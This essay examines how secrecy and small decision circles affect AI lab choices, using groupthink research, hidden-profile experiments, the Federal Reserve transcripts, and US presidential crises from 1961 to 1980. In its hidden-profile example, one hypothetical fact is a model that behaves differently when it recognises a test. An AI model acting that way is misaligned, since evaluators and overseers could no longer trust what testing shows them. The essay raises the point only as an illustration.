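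Cohesion, which Janis considered the most important condition for groupthink, had the least support. In three of the studies, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups did. A lab therefore has little reason to worry just because its safety team gets on well.

Whether groupthink conditions lead to worse decisions is also in doubt. Turner and Pratkanis conclude that few experiments have produced the bad decisions the theory predicts. Esser counts several that did, including one of his own, but the first analysis of that experiment showed no effect. One appeared only after he and his co-author regrouped the participants by how cohesive they said they felt.

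Scholars disagree about what to do with groupthink theory. Aldag and Fuller, in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), proposed replacing it with a general model of how groups solve problems. Esser thought it was too early to judge. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years and suggested that scholars had accepted groupthink with the same uncritical agreement the theory describes. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of its 24 variables. The evidence doesn't support the theory's full causal chain, but it does suggest that groups consider less when the leader announces a preference early, and probably also when they have no set method for comparing options. The evidence that insulation does harm comes mostly from historical cases.

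### When each member holds one piece

Need-to-know rules create another problem, which can arise even if nobody feels any pressure to agree. Suppose that three managers must choose between launching a model now and delaying it. All three know two facts in favour of launching: the model passed its standard tests, and customers are waiting. Each also knows one fact in favour of delay that the others do not:

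- The first has seen the model behave differently when it recognises a test.
- The second knows that a safety filter fails in long conversations.
- The third knows that monitoring will not be ready for another week.

Each manager knows the same two reasons to launch and a different reason to delay. If all the reasons carry equal weight, all three managers vote to launch, even though together they know three reasons to delay and only two to launch. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a decision in which the best option looks inferior to the group's members until they combine what they know.

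Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first experiment of this kind in 1985. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president, one designed to be the best. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose that candidate, but only 18% did when the researchers divided some of the information among the members so that nobody saw the candidate's full advantage.

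Discussion favours facts that everyone already knows, because more people can bring them up. If each manager has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), while a fact known to only one comes up 40% of the time. The three reasons for delay, each known to one manager, all come up only 6% of the time (0.4³).

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, tasks in which members must pool what each knows to find the best option, in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. The divided groups did better when they brought up more of the facts that only one member held. But other experiments indicate that almost half of all groups would fail even if members exchanged everything relevant, because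 people judge new facts in light of the preference they arrived with.

These experiments show how badly groups do with a hidden profile, but they can't show how often one occurs, because the researchers build the task so that the shared facts mislead. In ordinary decisions, the shared facts may well point the right way. Compartmentalization probably makes hidden profiles more common, since more facts are then known to only one person. Wartime Oak Ridge had one, with the facts split between the Army and the physicists. A lab could reduce the risk by giving at least one person the whole file before they form a preference.

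### Why secret information seems better

Members of a closed group also have to weigh secret information against what outsiders say in public. In three experiments on US foreign policy, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (*The Secrecy Heuristic*, 2014) found that people take secrecy as a sign of quality.

In one of these experiments, 56 undergraduates read two real government papers from the 1990s that took opposite sides on a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified. Students who thought the Council's paper had been secret rated its quality at 8 out of 11 on average, while those who thought it had always been public gave it 6.89. Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* quotes the researchers as saying that most participants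 thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned. In another experiment, people also thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions were based on secret information.

The rule of thumb has some basis. Sources and Methods (2013), a blog about intelligence analysis, noted in its summary of the paper that secret information is sometimes better, particularly in strategic contexts. This is often true in a lab, where staff have tested an unreleased model that outside critics have never used. But the students rated identical text higher when it was labeled secret, so the label itself had an effect. Executives might be less impressed by the label than undergraduates are, because they handle confidential documents every day, or more impressed, because their own status depends partly on having access. The experiments did not test people in that position.

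If the effect holds for executives, it would make a closed group slower to accept correction. The group would give an outside researcher's published warning less weight than a confidential internal memo of the same quality. A board would also judge the group's conclusions to be sounder if it received them under strict secrecy.

### What one outsider adds

People with the same training and documents tend to miss the same things, so adding more of them does little to help. The following numbers are invented to show how much this can matter.

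Suppose that a decision contains one serious flaw. With probability 0.4 it lies where all insiders are blind, perhaps because they all rely on the same faulty test. Otherwise, each insider independently catches it with probability 0.3. The chance that at least one of *n* insiders catches the flaw is then

0.6 × (1 − 0.7^*n*).

However large *n* becomes, this cannot exceed 60%. Now add one outsider who also has a 0.3 chance of catching the flaw but doesn't share the blind spot. The chance becomes

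0.6 × (1 − 0.7^(*n*+1)) + 0.4 × 0.3.

| Reviewers | Chance that someone catches the flaw |
|---|---|
| Three insiders | 39% |
| Four insiders | 46% |
| Ten insiders | 58% |
| Three insiders and one outsider | 58% |
| Three insiders and two outsiders | 70% |

Adding one outsider helps as much here as adding seven insiders, and lets only one more person into the secret. The outsider can also be less skilled than the insiders, since one who caught the flaw only about 10% of the time would help as much as a fourth insider. This matters because someone new to a project will miss things that its staff would notice.

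The result depends heavily on the size of the blind spot. If only one flaw in ten were in the blind spot, ten insiders would catch 87% of flaws, while three insiders and one outsider would catch 71%. A lab cannot easily measure its own blind spots, but it can check afterwards how often outsiders reported serious problems that no employee had raised. The calculation also assumes that the outsider sees the relevant material and that the lab acts on what the outsider finds.

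### What publicity did to the Federal Reserve

The counterargument is that people think aloud more freely, and tell powerful people unwelcome things more readily, when the conversation stays private. War on the Rocks has made this case for foreign policy. The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its 19 members meet eight times a year, and 12 of them vote at any one time.

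Federal Reserve staff had taped the rate-setting committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. From November 1993, members therefore expected that the public would eventually read what they said. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would replace real debate with "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

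Formal votes reveal little about what happened next, because the committee usually votes almost unanimously. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) attributes this largely to the chair's power. Members disagree more in discussion. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) reports that between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations members voiced differed from the final decision, while only 7% of votes were dissents. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) examined the discussions at 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals once they knew about the transcripts.

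Publication also changed how members prepared and debated. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to compare the transcripts from four years before and four years after the change. In the first main part of each meeting, when members present their prepared views of the economy, they used 53% more numbers after the change. In the second, when they respond to the chairman's proposal, the debate became more like a series of speeches. Members spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions.

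Around 1993, the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections, and the economy moved from recession to growth. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings, on the theory that newcomers have more reason to build a reputation. In the prepared part, newcomers increased their use of numbers more than veterans did and covered a wider range of topics. In the policy debate, their statements fell by about a third of the earlier average and their questions by about half, relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. They also became more likely to go along with Greenspan.

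To weigh better preparation against greater conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how much a member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues talked about later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan. They conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. This is suggestive, but a member can influence the agenda and still be wrong. The evidence on preparation is also in some doubt. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a made-up date of October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the prepared part rose by a similar amount, although that rise was not statistically significant.

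Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate whether the recommendations themselves improved. They too found less disagreement after 1993, on average. But by their estimate, publication raised the overall chance that a member recommended the right policy, with fewer errors in recessions and more in booms. They suggest that members with a standing preference for high or low rates restrained it to look like unbiased experts. Nobody can observe what the right interest rate was, so the researchers inferred it from the pattern of members' recommendations, using a model that assumes some members always know it. This makes the result less secure than the findings on how members spoke.

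But they also found that the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks gave more weight to unemployment in their own districts once they knew their words would be made public. This made their recommendations less accurate relative to those of the governors in Washington. A lab's executives might likewise speak for the benefit of investors or regulators if they expected a transcript to be published.

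Publication can also push the real argument into private conversations before the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that in his early days the chairman visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such talks explain their results, because the results are stronger for the regional presidents, who work outside Washington. The committee also broadly follows a federal law that discourages informal meetings of the whole body. A company has no such rule, so its executives could easily decide on a launch by telephone.

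### Review by a few informed critics

The Fed's members became more cautious because a wide audience could judge each of them by name. A few cleared reviewers would not necessarily make a lab's staff more cautious, because they can look for errors in a decision without publicly naming who made them. But junior staff would still have a motive to conform if the reviewers reported on individuals to the executives who decide promotions.

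Some experiments suggest that people decide more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. In a 1991 study that Esser reviews, Marceline Kroon and colleagues had students play prison administrators during a riot. Groups that knew they would be held accountable found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and made less risky decisions. Their decisions were also better, according to a single rater. In a second study, accountability made groups of men share influence more evenly and question their decision for longer, but it did not have these effects on groups of women. These results are modest support for review, and they come from students with little at stake.

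At the Fed, members seem to have prepared better for the part of the meeting they could prepare for, but they conformed more in the unscripted debate. A lab could therefore give reviewers the test results, the options it rejected and its written reasons, and leave the conversation itself unrecorded. Central banks already use similar arrangements. In 2014, for example, the Bank of England published minutes of its meetings but no transcripts.

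The drawback is that reviewers would not know whether anyone in the room had objected. Written dissent, such as the internal criticism that accompanies Anthropic's Risk Reports, can partly make up for this. But employees who expect their managers to recognise their writing may still hold back criticism.

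## What happened when US presidents decided in secret?

Three secret decisions by US presidents are better evidence than experiments on students of how a closed group behaves when lives depend on it. John F. Kennedy sent Cuban exiles to invade Cuba in April 1961, and in October 1962 he chose how to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles on the island. Jimmy Carter sent a force into Iran in April 1980 to free American hostages. The invasion and the rescue failed, and official inquiries later examined both in detail. Kennedy taped many of his meetings during the missile crisis. Readers can use these records to check whom each president left out, what those people knew and whether leaving them out kept the secret.

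### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

In March 1960 President Eisenhower approved a CIA plan to build up resistance inside Cuba to Fidel Castro's government. By November the agency had turned the plan into a seaborne invasion. About 1,500 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs on 17 April 1961, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

The CIA's inspector general and his staff then interviewed about 125 employees. Kirkpatrick (1961), in *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961*, put most of the blame on the agency. He said one of its worst mistakes was failing to get a "cold and objective appraisal" from experienced people outside the operation. The agency's three senior advisory staffs had little say, and its Project Review Committee never reviewed the project.

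US intelligence estimated that Castro had an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000, so the plan needed Cubans to rise up once the exiles landed. A unit of four officers inside the section preparing the invasion was responsible for judging whether they would. Robert Amory, who headed the agency's separate branch of analysts, had no official part in the project. Admiral Jerauld Wright, who worked with the analysts responsible for national estimates, was briefed in early February, but the board that wrote those estimates never assessed the plan. In Kirkpatrick's view, the government's latest studies of Cuba already contained clear warnings that the plan needed rethinking.

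Secrecy rules also kept information from people working on the operation. The chief of the project's intelligence-collection section had no clearance for aerial photographs and could not enter the war room. The Miami base, which ran agents in Cuba, did not know when the invasion would come. The resistance did not know either, so it could hardly have risen up that day, however large it was.

The project became known despite these exclusions. *The New York Times* described a US-backed training base in Guatemala on its front page in January 1961, and Castro had agents among the exiles in Miami. The CIA did hide the fleet's approach to the beaches, which was the part most worth keeping secret. An analyst could have judged the chances of an uprising without knowing which beach the exiles would use.

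The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reviewed an early version of the plan and gave it a "fair chance" of success. Brigadier General David Gray, who led the review, later said he had meant about a 30% chance. Others read the phrase as encouragement, and Kirkpatrick described the evaluation as favourable. The CIA then changed the landing site and presented the final version to the Chiefs only orally. The Chiefs later said that their staffs therefore couldn't study it properly, and that they had regarded the operation as the CIA's responsibility.

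Kennedy also heard objections. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., then a White House aide, opposed the invasion in private memoranda but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told him not to press the matter because the president had made up his mind. Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, learned of the plan largely from press reports and rumour. He gave the president a memorandum against it and then denounced it to the assembled advisers on 4 April. Fulbright was right about the invasion, and he could object partly because the secret had leaked. Kennedy later told an editor of *The New York Times* that fuller reporting might have saved him from a colossal mistake.

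One serious error came from people who had all the necessary clearances. On the evening before the landing, Kennedy cancelled the air strikes meant to destroy the rest of Castro's air force. Secretary of State Dean Rusk offered to let two senior CIA officials telephone the president to argue for the strikes. They declined, although the project's military chief had warned one of them that cancellation would be disastrous. Rusk concluded the strikes were not vital. Kirkpatrick thought Kennedy might never have received clear advice on how much the landing depended on the strikes, partly because the CIA had left no formal written plan with him.

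### The missile crisis, 1962

Eighteen months later, Kennedy and many of the same advisers again deliberated in secret. On 16 October 1962 he learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. He gathered a group of advisers that became known as the ExComm, short for Executive Committee of the National Security Council. They kept the discovery secret for six days, though by 21 October reporters had worked out much of the story. Kennedy had to ask newspaper publishers to hold it until he spoke to the nation the next evening.

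By the participants' accounts, the ExComm worked differently from the group that had approved the invasion. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings, which made it easier for members to disagree with his early views. He brought in specialists on the Soviet Union, including Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. Members split into teams, wrote up the competing options and criticised each other's papers. Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, had the job of attacking weak arguments.

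The group's preferences changed over the week. On the first day, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara presented three basic options, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. At that point Kennedy leaned towards bombing the missile sites. But the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and bombing would kill Soviet soldiers. A naval blockade would stop further shipments and give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to retreat, and Kennedy could still order an attack later. He chose the blockade on 20 October.

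Kennedy briefed congressional leaders only about two hours before his speech on the 22nd. Fulbright, an outsider who had been right about the Bay of Pigs, now urged a full invasion. He had good judgement, but he was reacting on the spot to facts that the ExComm had discussed for nearly a week, so he had no real chance to find a mistake.

An invasion would have been more dangerous than anyone in Washington knew. Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against troops, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that this remained secret for three decades. When a Soviet general disclosed it at a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara had to steady himself against a table. So even in the better process of 1962, Kennedy and his advisers compared their options without knowing a fact that might have decided between them. Luck also played a part in avoiding war. *The Cuban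 Missile Crisis @ 60* (Blanton, 2022) describes a cascade of human errors on 27 October that nearly started a world war.

### What the tapes changed

Much of the early history of the crisis came from memoirs by members of the ExComm, above all Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*. Historians have since used the president's tapes to correct that history. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, consider the tapes notable for their candour, because only the president and possibly his brother knew about them. The tapes are incomplete because the ExComm held several of its main debates on the blockade at the State Department, where there were no microphones.

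In the best-known correction to the story of the Cuban missile crisis, the historian Sheldon Stern, writing for the History News Network, says the tapes prove that the "Trollope ploy" never really happened. Khrushchev first offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and on 27 October he also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In the traditional story, Robert Kennedy suggested accepting the first offer and ignoring the second. Historians named this the Trollope ploy after a plot device in Anthony Trollope's novels.

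In fact, Kennedy traded away the Jupiter missiles. On the tapes from 27 October, he argues repeatedly that the United States will have to deal with Khrushchev's demand, while most of his advisers resist. That evening he sent his brother Robert to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles would be removed if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein calls this a hedged promise and finds that the president and some advisers had been more flexible in private from the early days than the memoirs admitted. According to the History News Network, Robert Kennedy had strongly opposed the trade.

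Only nine US officials knew of the deal, according to a National Security Archive briefing republished by Portside. Vice President Lyndon Johnson and the CIA director did not know of it, though both were members of the ExComm. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how the deal stayed secret for 25 years. Robert Kennedy returned a letter in which Khrushchev tried to confirm the terms, saying that such a document could ruin his career if it surfaced. President Kennedy misled his three living predecessors about the outcome. After Robert Kennedy died, Sorensen removed references to the deal from the diaries that became *Thirteen Days*.

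In this case, a smaller circle probably made a better decision possible. If Kennedy had put the bargain to the full ExComm, its opponents might have blocked or leaked it, and Khrushchev might have found it harder to accept a deal that Washington was arguing about in public. The secrecy protected both NATO's confidence in American promises and the Kennedys' reputations, and it is hard to say how much each motive counted.

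But the secret also made the decision harder to learn from. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had urged Kennedy early on to consider a trade. In December 1962 a magazine article quoted an unnamed official as saying that Stevenson "wanted a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that appeased Hitler. According to the historian Gregg Herken, cited by the National Security Archive, Kennedy had pencilled that line into the draft himself. Stevenson could not point out that Kennedy had taken his advice, because he did not know about the deal. For a generation, officials and scholars studied the crisis as a victory for firmness alone. Johnson, who also did not know, was president when the United States escalated the war in Vietnam, though nobody can show that the truth would have changed his decisions there.

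### The Iran hostage rescue, 1980

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Military planners spent more than five months preparing a rescue. Eight helicopters were to fly nearly 600 nautical miles at night from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to a desert site called Desert One. Transport planes would meet them there with fuel and the rescue troops. The helicopters would carry the troops to a hiding place near Tehran, and the assault would follow the next night.

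The commander had decided he needed at least six working helicopters at Desert One. On 24 April 1980, one crew landed after a warning of rotor-blade failure and abandoned its aircraft. Another turned back in thick dust after several instruments failed. A third reached the site with a broken hydraulic pump, leaving five in working order. Carter agreed to call off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter struck a transport plane, and eight men died.

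Six senior officers, led by Admiral James Holloway, investigated the operation for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None of them had taken part in it. The public version of their findings, *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), usually called the Holloway report, concluded that secrecy was essential and that the planners had preserved it. People on the edges of the project guessed what was coming and kept quiet. But secrecy had also ruled out many steps that could have improved the chances of success, and the officers thought most of these would not have endangered the secret.

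Early on, the planners considered setting up a small, independent group of experienced people to criticise the plan, but decided against it for fear of leaks and ended up reviewing their own work. The Joint Chiefs also went without the staff who normally studied plans for them. They relied on oral briefings because, as far as Holloway's group could find, nobody issued a complete written plan. Holloway's group would have brought in only "several additional individuals" to work apart from the planners, which is too few to add much to the risk of a leak.

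Similarly, the whole force never rehearsed the final plan, although parts of it trained together and some exercises went well. Several units trained at different sites around the country, and some transport crews flew home after exercises and sent in comments instead of joining the helicopter crews to discuss problems. A full rehearsal would probably have exposed the confusion over who was in command at Desert One.

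The dust is the clearest case of information not reaching the people who needed it. By December 1979, the planners had a 1970 intelligence survey that described the phenomenon, and a table in the plan's weather annex showed how often dust occurred by place and month. Yet the pilots said nobody had told them about it. To protect the secret, the task force had kept its weather team away from the aircrews and passed forecasts through an intelligence officer. The pilots could not question the forecasters, who did not hear the pilots' concerns. The planners also rejected a weather flight along the route because another aircraft might attract attention.

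Radio silence made the problem worse. The crew that turned back was a few minutes from the edge of the dust, and its commander later said he would have continued if he had known the air was clear at Desert One. With his helicopter, the force would have had the six it needed. The mission might still have failed, because the helicopters arrived up to 85 minutes late and had little darkness left.

The number of helicopters is harder to judge. The planners raised it from four to eight as the rescue force grew, and 18 months of maintenance data seemed to support that number. Holloway's group thought a planner without secrecy constraints would have asked for at least ten, probably eleven, or twelve based on peacetime data. The *Nimitz* could have carried a few more, and Desert One had fuel for at least ten.

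Two extra helicopters could have made it much more likely that at least six would be fit to continue from Desert One. If each helicopter had an 80% chance of being fit, independently of the others, the chance of having at least six would be about 80% with eight helicopters and 97% with ten. At the rate seen on the night, five out of eight, the chances would be 37% and 69%. This calculation overstates the gain, because the same dust could disable several helicopters at once. The officers also warned against assuming that more helicopters would have saved the mission.

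Carter also made his decision without his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, who was on holiday when the president chose to go ahead at a meeting on 11 April. Vance's deputy attended in his place. When Vance returned, he argued against the rescue, failed to persuade the president and resigned. He objected to using any force while diplomacy continued, so a better flight plan would not have addressed his concern.

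William Odom, a general on the staff of the National Security Council, gave a harsher verdict on the military after reading the full classified report. In *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*, he wrote that he had watched a briefing of the Joint Chiefs and wondered how they could know what they claimed to know about the plan's feasibility. He thought secrecy had aggravated most of the other major problems, but he also blamed rivalry between the services, improvised appointments and unclear lines of command. He took some of the blame himself because he had vouched for the operation after seeing too little of the rehearsals. His superiors had also left him out of the final briefings.

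The government let the public read this criticism much sooner than it had after the Bay of Pigs. The State Department's *Editorial Note* dates the Holloway report to July 1980 and the release of an unclassified version to that August. The military drew on the lessons when it created a permanent Special Operations Command, according to the Department of Defense's *Failed Iran Hostage Rescue Continues to Teach Lessons 45 Years Later* (2025). By contrast, only a handful of senior officers could read Kirkpatrick's report in 1961, and it angered them, according to a CIA history of the inquiry. The public did not see it until 1998.

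### What can three cases prove?

Two of these cases are well known because they ended badly. Janis's *Groupthink* also started from fiascos, and governments rarely order an inquiry into a secret operation that worked. Studying mostly failures makes common habits look like causes. If nine out of ten secret operations went ahead without independent review, inquiries would find that nine out of ten failures had no such review, even if review made no difference.

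A fair test would need a sample of secret decisions chosen without regard to how they ended, such as the surveillance programmes begun after 2001 and the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Nobody has assembled such a sample, but two earlier operations suggest that how a decision is made is only loosely connected to how it turns out. In 1954 the CIA overthrew the government of Guatemala with a small exile force. Some of the officers who later worked on the Bay of Pigs had planned that operation in a similarly closed way, and its success probably made them overconfident. In 1970 American troops raided the Son Tay camp in North Vietnam to free prisoners of war. They had rehearsed at length and used transport planes to guide their helicopters, a precaution that Odom thought it was inexcusable to omit in 1980. They reached the camp but found no prisoners, because the North Vietnamese had already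 moved them.

Hindsight is another problem, as the Holloway report acknowledges when it notes that the evidence for eight helicopters may have been persuasive at the time. Richard Bissell, who ran the Bay of Pigs project, rejected much of the inspector general's criticism. His *Analysis by CIA Deputy Director for Plans Bissell, January 18*, written in 1962, put more weight on decisions in Washington, especially those that denied the exiles control of the air. Kirkpatrick, the inspector general, had already answered that kind of argument. He thought a better-run project would not have left the president to settle such a question at the last minute. He also thought Castro might well have crushed the landing even with the strikes, though neither he nor Bissell could test his claim.

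Some of the evidence does not depend on hindsight. The intelligence studies on Cuba, the military chief's warning about the air strikes and the table of dust frequencies all existed before the operations failed. Relevant knowledge was therefore available, but it either did not reach the people who could have used it or did not persuade them. This does not show that the operations would have succeeded if they had acted on it.

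Other explanations give the closed group less weight. In 1998 the organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis had not had. He concluded that Kennedy had judged his options mainly by their political consequences, and that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis thought. Kennedy had inherited the plan from Eisenhower, a popular general, and had promised in his campaign to be tough on Castro. In *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998), the psychologist Bertram Raven proposed a "runaway norm", in which group members push each other towards ever bolder positions.

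Kirkpatrick's report contains evidence for Kramer's view, although Kirkpatrick was not looking for it. Cancelling the invasion would have embarrassed the government, because the disappointed exiles would have complained widely. The planners moved the landing from a site near mountains, where the exiles might have survived as guerrillas, to one surrounded by swamp, largely to make the operation look less American. For the same reason, the CIA flew obsolete bombers and withheld a type of surgical tent that investigators could have traced to the United States. Secrecy did harm here even without excluding anyone, because officials weakened the plan to protect a cover story that newspaper readers no longer believed.

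Kennedy may have been willing to take a risk for political reasons, and he may have underestimated it because the analysts were excluded. If he believed the optimistic forecasts, an independent estimate of the chances of an uprising might have persuaded him to cancel, which he reserved the right to do until the day before the landing. If he mainly feared looking weak, he might have read the estimate and gone ahead anyway. Review might likewise fail at a lab whose chief executive has promised investors a launch date. A reviewer can correct an estimate of the risk, but if the chief executive already knows the risk and prefers it to a delay, someone else needs the power to block the launch.

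## Do red teams and devil's advocates correct a closed group?

The planners of the Iran rescue decided against bringing in a small group of critics because they feared leaks. Other organisations have shared their secrets with critics and assigned them to object. Experiments suggest that this improves decisions somewhat, but in the best-documented secret cases the critics rarely improved the outcome.

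People often use the names for these critics interchangeably, although the roles differ.

| Form | What the critic does | Does the critic believe the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Argues against the group's preferred view because someone assigned the task | Not necessarily |
| Competing analysis | Answers the same question from the same evidence, separately from the first team | Usually |
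| Red team | Attacks a plan, estimate or system, often by playing the adversary | Usually, though instructions to be sceptical may slant the overall verdict |
| Authentic dissent | Objects without being asked | Yes |

The devil's advocate is the oldest of the assigned roles. Pope Sixtus V created it in the late sixteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood, according to Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (2023).

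### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for groups to reach a strategic decision. Some groups talked until they agreed. Others used devil's advocacy, in which some members criticise a plan that the rest have drawn up. A third set used dialectical inquiry, in which the critics must also build a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to work together again.

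In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better work than their own members did on average, while consensus groups did not. The consensus groups seem to have missed some of what their most capable members knew.

Researchers disagree about whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. The 1986 study found that dialectical inquiry exposed better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the opposite in 25 groups, though the groups with a devil's advocate took longer to produce a plan. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers played a business game, and those who used dialectical inquiry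 ended in a better long-term position than those who used devil's advocacy or consensus. Because these results conflict, a lab has little reason to prefer one method to the other.

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. But the usual comparison was weak. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, describe it as an approach based on expert advice without conflict, so a lab that already argues about its launches might gain less. De Dreu and Weingart also report that the benefit of disagreement disappears quickly when the conflict becomes intense.

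Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments that supposedly came from three other people but that the researchers had written. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some conditions the third wanted a high award, and the researchers told the participant either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to take that position, while keeping the arguments identical.

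Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further support for their original view, while those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered more sides of the question. In a second study, published in 2001, Nemeth and two colleagues counted and rated the solutions that groups proposed. They tried three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view matched the assigned position, one whose real view opposed it, and one whose real view was unknown. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of the three, so even a person who believed the objection lost some influence when told to make it.

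The arguments were the same throughout the first experiment, so the difference must have come from what participants believed about the speaker. Nemeth's explanation is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Behavioral Scientist). A sincere objection is also evidence in itself. Suppose that one in ten of a group's assessments is wrong. If a devil's advocate objects to every assessment, an objection leaves the chance of an error at 10%. If a sincere critic objects to 60% of the wrong assessments and 15% of the right ones, an objection raises the chance of an error to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.135), or about 31%, before anyone has considered the argument.

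Nemeth's results suggest that a group should look for someone who already disagrees before it appoints a devil's advocate. They do not show that assigned dissent is useless, because she measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether anyone reached the right answer.

### Israel's permanent devil's advocate

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence directorate, Aman, had thought war unlikely. Aman then created a unit to challenge its own assessments, and the unit still exists. Yosef Kuperwasser, who ran Aman's research division until 2006, describes the unit's work in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers whom the analysts respect write papers against the division's conclusions and examine disasters that the defence establishment considers unlikely. Their memos go straight to Aman's director and all major decision-makers,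 so the division cannot suppress them.

Analysts can also write "different opinion" memos that disagree with their own department. Kuperwasser says senior officers do not criticise those who do, yet analysts rarely write them. He suggests that the official assessment may already include their views. Analysts may also worry that a memo could harm their careers.

The unit has been right on important occasions without preventing the damage. During the 2006 Lebanon war, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's missile defences because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such missiles. The devil's advocate had argued from reports that it did. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* counts this among the cases where the unit had an impact, but the warning evidently did not lead the crew to switch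 on the defences.

In September 2023 the head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit challenged the view that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet in Gaza. He sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September and made the same case at two intelligence meetings. Hamas attacked on 7 October. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* repeats this account from a television report that quoted a letter he wrote that December. By then he had reason to stress his foresight, but others can check his notes because they were dated and many people received them.

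In the letter he argued on political grounds that progress towards an Israeli-Saudi agreement and a recovery by the rival Palestinian Authority would push Hamas to act. Junior analysts and border sentries also raised the alarm several times, and their superiors ignored them, according to IDA, an American defence research institute. An Israeli military review panel, whose findings Israel National News reported, concluded that units had gathered high-quality information before the attack and that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence. A former head of the devil's advocate unit argues in The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* that a strategic warning must draw on all sources to be credible. In 2023 one officer had access to the leaders and a general argument, while people far below him had the specific facts.

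Four warnings in one month also do not show how often the unit is right. A unit that keeps predicting trouble will eventually be right, so judging it fairly would require knowing how many of its warnings were false alarms.

INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a 2023 history of the unit by three authors who used internal Aman documents. They found that the unit works best when Aman's chief trusts its head, and that its criticism strains relations with the research division, which can shut the critics out of routine discussions and leave them less informed. They consider the unit successful if it makes the analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, even if its own assessment proves wrong. The warnings of September 2023 might meet this lenient standard.

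### Team B

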